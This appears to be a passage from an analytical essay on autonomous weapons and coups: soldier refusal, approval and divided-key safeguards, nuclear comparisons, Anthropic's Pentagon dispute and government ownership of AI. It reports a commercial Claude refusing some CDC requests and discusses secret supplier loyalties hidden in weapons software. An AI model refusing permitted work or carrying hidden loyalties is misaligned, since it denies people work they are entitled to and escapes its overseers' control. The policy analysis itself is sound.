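The head of state is the most worrying case because the head of state already has the authority that everyone else on the list would have to steal or fake. A commander who used thirty machines to attack the capital would still face the rest of the armed forces. An administrator might reach every machine in the country, but would struggle to get them armed and launched once people noticed.

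These obstacles are weaker when a head of state, who usually has no direct access to the machines, works with an administrator who has that access but no authority. If a president persuaded a handful of administrators to route orders straight to the machines, the officers in between might learn of an attack only after it had begun. An armed force can guard against this by having the machines also check for a commander's signature and ensuring that no administrator can remove the check alone.

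A supplier's hidden instructions would be hard to find because they might take effect only in circumstances that nobody tests. Amodei, who heads an AI company, admits that it is awkward to put such companies on the list. He thinks the main things they lack are the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. A company that sells weapons software to a state already has some access to that infrastructure.

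### How often soldiers refuse

One reply is that refusal has never been a dependable check, because soldiers often obey unlawful orders. In July 1942, for example, the commander of a German reserve police battalion of about 500 men told them they were to shoot the Jews of Józefów, in Poland, and offered to excuse anyone who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward at once. Others dropped out during the day, but the battalion killed around 1,500 people.

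Leaders can also replace people who refuse. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities arrested him and later imprisoned him. The 38th entered the city under other officers and did some of the worst killing.

Yet refusal to obey orders has defeated several attempts to seize power. In April 1961, four French generals took control of Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio, many conscripts who heard him stopped obeying the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed on its third day.

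When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, few soldiers at the National Assembly openly refused orders, but most moved slowly and avoided violence. This gave lawmakers time to vote it down. The Constitutional Court later credited citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police. An autonomous unit with power and a valid order would not delay in this way.

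Soldiers' refusal to obey orders doesn't have to be common to matter. It has worked when many people doubted the order at once and when delay helped the other side. It has done much less for victims without powerful allies, as at Józefów. These cases probably understate its effect, because historians can't count the orders that leaders never gave for fear that soldiers would disobey.

The Algiers revolt also supports a different reply. The generals were disobeying an elected government, so machines that obeyed only that government would have made their revolt harder. Autonomous weapons could therefore protect a country against a coup by its officers while making it easier for an elected leader to stay in power illegally. Which danger matters more depends on the country, and a government with a history of military coups against it may reasonably fear its generals more than its president.

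### Records, emotions and supplies

Roboticists such as Arkin have long hoped that machines could behave better than soldiers because they don't act from fear or revenge. Before American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in 1968, mines and booby traps had killed and wounded men in their company, and many of the survivors wanted revenge. A machine would have had no such motive. But it would also have lacked the disgust and pity that led some men at Józefów to drop out. Replacing soldiers with machines might therefore prevent some atrocities that soldiers would commit on their own initiative, but make it easier for leaders to order others.

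Good logs from the machines could deter leaders too. But a leader who takes power illegally also gains control of the archives and the prosecutors. Logs are a much better deterrent if someone outside the leader's control holds a copy and the leader expects to lose office one day.

The reply about supplies is stronger. Drones need people to charge, arm, repair and transport them. If one technician can look after 50, a fleet of 10 million needs 200,000 technicians, as many people as in a large army. Even 3,000 drones would need 60. These people could refuse to work, and they would be hard to replace quickly.

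This check may come too late, however. A technician who charges a drone may not know how it will be used the next day, and when the technicians learn of an unlawful attack, every machine they have already loaded can still fly at least once. The South Korean crisis lasted about six hours, so a strike by maintenance staff the next morning would have been too late. A strike would do more against a long occupation or months of repression, when the machines need fresh batteries every day.

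### Safeguards

If machines remove many of the people who could refuse, a force can deliberately put some back. The simplest way is to require more than one person to approve an order. Suppose one officer in ten would sign a particular unlawful order. If two officers chosen at random must both sign, the chance that both are willing is:

**0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 percent**

But a head of state who can appoint and dismiss officers can pick willing ones instead of choosing at random. A staff of a hundred would include about ten willing officers, and the head of state needs only two. The second approval therefore protects against a rogue commander or administrator much better than against a head of state, unless it comes from someone the head of state can't dismiss. Amodei suggests that oversight may have to involve branches of government other than the executive.

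A judge or a committee of legislators could approve a policy, because staff write it before launch and it may stay in force for hours. They could not approve each target in a fast battle. Approval by several people suits command by policy better than piloted strikes, where there may be no document to sign. A sensible rule might require outside approval only for rare and dangerous changes, such as arming machines inside the country or raising the number of them that one headquarters may launch.

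Dividing control of the units among several commands also means a leader has to win over more people. If six commands each hold the keys to a sixth of the force, nobody can launch all of it alone, and a stolen key exposes only that sixth. Using different suppliers would similarly limit the danger of a secret loyalty built into one supplier's systems. But this division would cause more conflicting orders and poorer coordination in a real war. The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command would weaken the safeguard of divided control if it held every key.

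Davidson and colleagues want military AI to follow the law rather than whoever is in charge. A machine built to reject clearly unlawful orders would come closest to replacing the soldier who refuses them. Current language models could probably recognise an order to fire on an unarmed crowd outside parliament as unlawful. But a careful leader would word the order differently, such as an instruction to disable any vehicle approaching a government building, which sounds like ordinary security and might be lawful on another day. The machine would also have to tell which of two people claiming to be president was the lawful one, and in a constitutional crisis the courts may not have decided yet.

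The safeguard also depends on who can change the software, since the leader's administrators could remove it by installing a version that accepts every order. An enemy could try to trigger refusals, for example by making a military convoy look like refugees. A reasonable compromise is for the machine to hold fire and refer a suspect order to a second authority, which causes delay but doesn't leave the force permanently unable to act.

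Outside inspectors could test the machines for hidden loyalties, check who holds the keys and confirm that the machines run the version that testers examined. They need job security to do this. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, including the Pentagon's. Inspectors would be harder to silence if they reported to the legislature and only the legislature could remove them.

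Limits on domestic use address the central fear most directly. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars federal troops from law enforcement, but the Insurrection Act lets the president use them in some emergencies, and the president largely decides what counts as one. A technical limit could back up the law by preventing the machines from arming inside the country's borders unless two branches of government had supplied codes. That would be awkward for air defences at home and unworkable for a country like Ukraine, which is fighting on its own territory. An enemy might also disarm machines abroad by spoofing their satellite navigation to show a position inside their home country.

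### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Nuclear forces have used some of these safeguards for decades. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and normally a second crew in another centre must do the same. Many nuclear weapons also have electronic locks that need a code from higher command. These measures make it very hard for one officer, or one crew, to start a nuclear war.

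Nuclear launch controls do not restrain the US president, who alone can order a launch and needs nobody's consent. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Proposals to use nuclear-style controls on drones as protection against a head of state therefore copy a system built for a different purpose.

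No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so launch crews can treat every real order as extraordinary. Armed forces use drones every day, however, and people who sign fifty routine policies a week may sign another without reading it. Nuclear weapons are also useless for holding a capital city or arresting legislators, whereas small drones could help with both. Governments can count warheads and lock them in guarded bunkers, but factories make drones in huge numbers, and anyone with access to the software can copy it.

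A drone force could have stricter approval procedures than a nuclear one when its commanders have more time. A president who believes that missiles are on the way may have only minutes to decide, but a commander planning a two-hour search for the next morning can usually wait for a second signature.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also refuse to cooperate. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and allow "any lawful use" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account.

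At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of its models. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps compel it to provide the models under the Defense Production Act. With 73 minutes left before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

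Amodei gave CBS two reasons for the limit on weapons: current AI was not reliable enough and might kill civilians or friendly troops, and nobody had settled who would oversee an army of drones without human soldiers. Better software weakens the objection about reliability but makes the one about oversight more pressing, because a more capable drone force needs fewer people. Amodei did not oppose such weapons in principle, and the company had offered to help develop prototypes in a closed test environment.

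CBS's interviewer objected that Boeing doesn't tell the military how to use its aircraft. Amodei replied that generals understand aircraft, but AI is new and changing fast, and its makers are good judges of what it can do reliably. That is a fair answer about reliability, but it doesn't give a company special standing to decide who should command an army. Amodei agreed that Congress should set the limits in the long run.

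Anthropic's limit was a weak check on power. The district court found that it was purely contractual, and that the company had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Amodei's statement that, to the company's knowledge, nobody had run into the limits is therefore weak evidence that nobody had crossed them. The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers. But the refusal made public an argument that might otherwise have stayed in a contract negotiation, much as a general's resignation can.

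The courts have split over the punishment. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She noted the government's concession that Anthropic's models were no riskier than any other "black box" AI, and that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court had earlier weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military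 obtains AI during a war.

The judges' concern about shutdowns has some basis even though Anthropic can't reach the Pentagon's copy of the model, because a supplier can limit a model through training, which needs no later access. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A similar refusal during a battle could lead to deaths, or prevent them if the order was unlawful, so the Pentagon needs to know before deployment exactly what a model will refuse.

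Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

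### The case for government ownership

If private limits are weak and possibly dangerous, the government could own the software. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. The government could also inspect and retrain the software, and couldn't lose it in a contract dispute. Ukraine's forces, by contrast, have depended on a private company's decisions about satellite coverage. Government ownership would also prevent the supplier from secretly controlling the machines, if government engineers could find anything the supplier had left behind.

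A government can have some independence from its software supplier without owning the software. The Pentagon already runs its version of Claude where Anthropic can't watch or change it. Ownership would mainly let the government retrain the model and so remove any refusals the supplier had built in. If the danger is that a head of state needs to persuade too few people, handing the software to the executive removes the supplier as another party that could refuse.

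The government could divide control of autonomous weapons between departments. After the Second World War, Congress put American nuclear weapons under a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and at first the armed forces had to ask the president to release them. A similar agency could hold the software and signing keys for autonomous weapons, and release them only for policies within limits set by Congress. In the nuclear case, though, the armed forces argued that they needed the bombs close at hand to respond quickly, and by the late 1960s they held nearly all of them.
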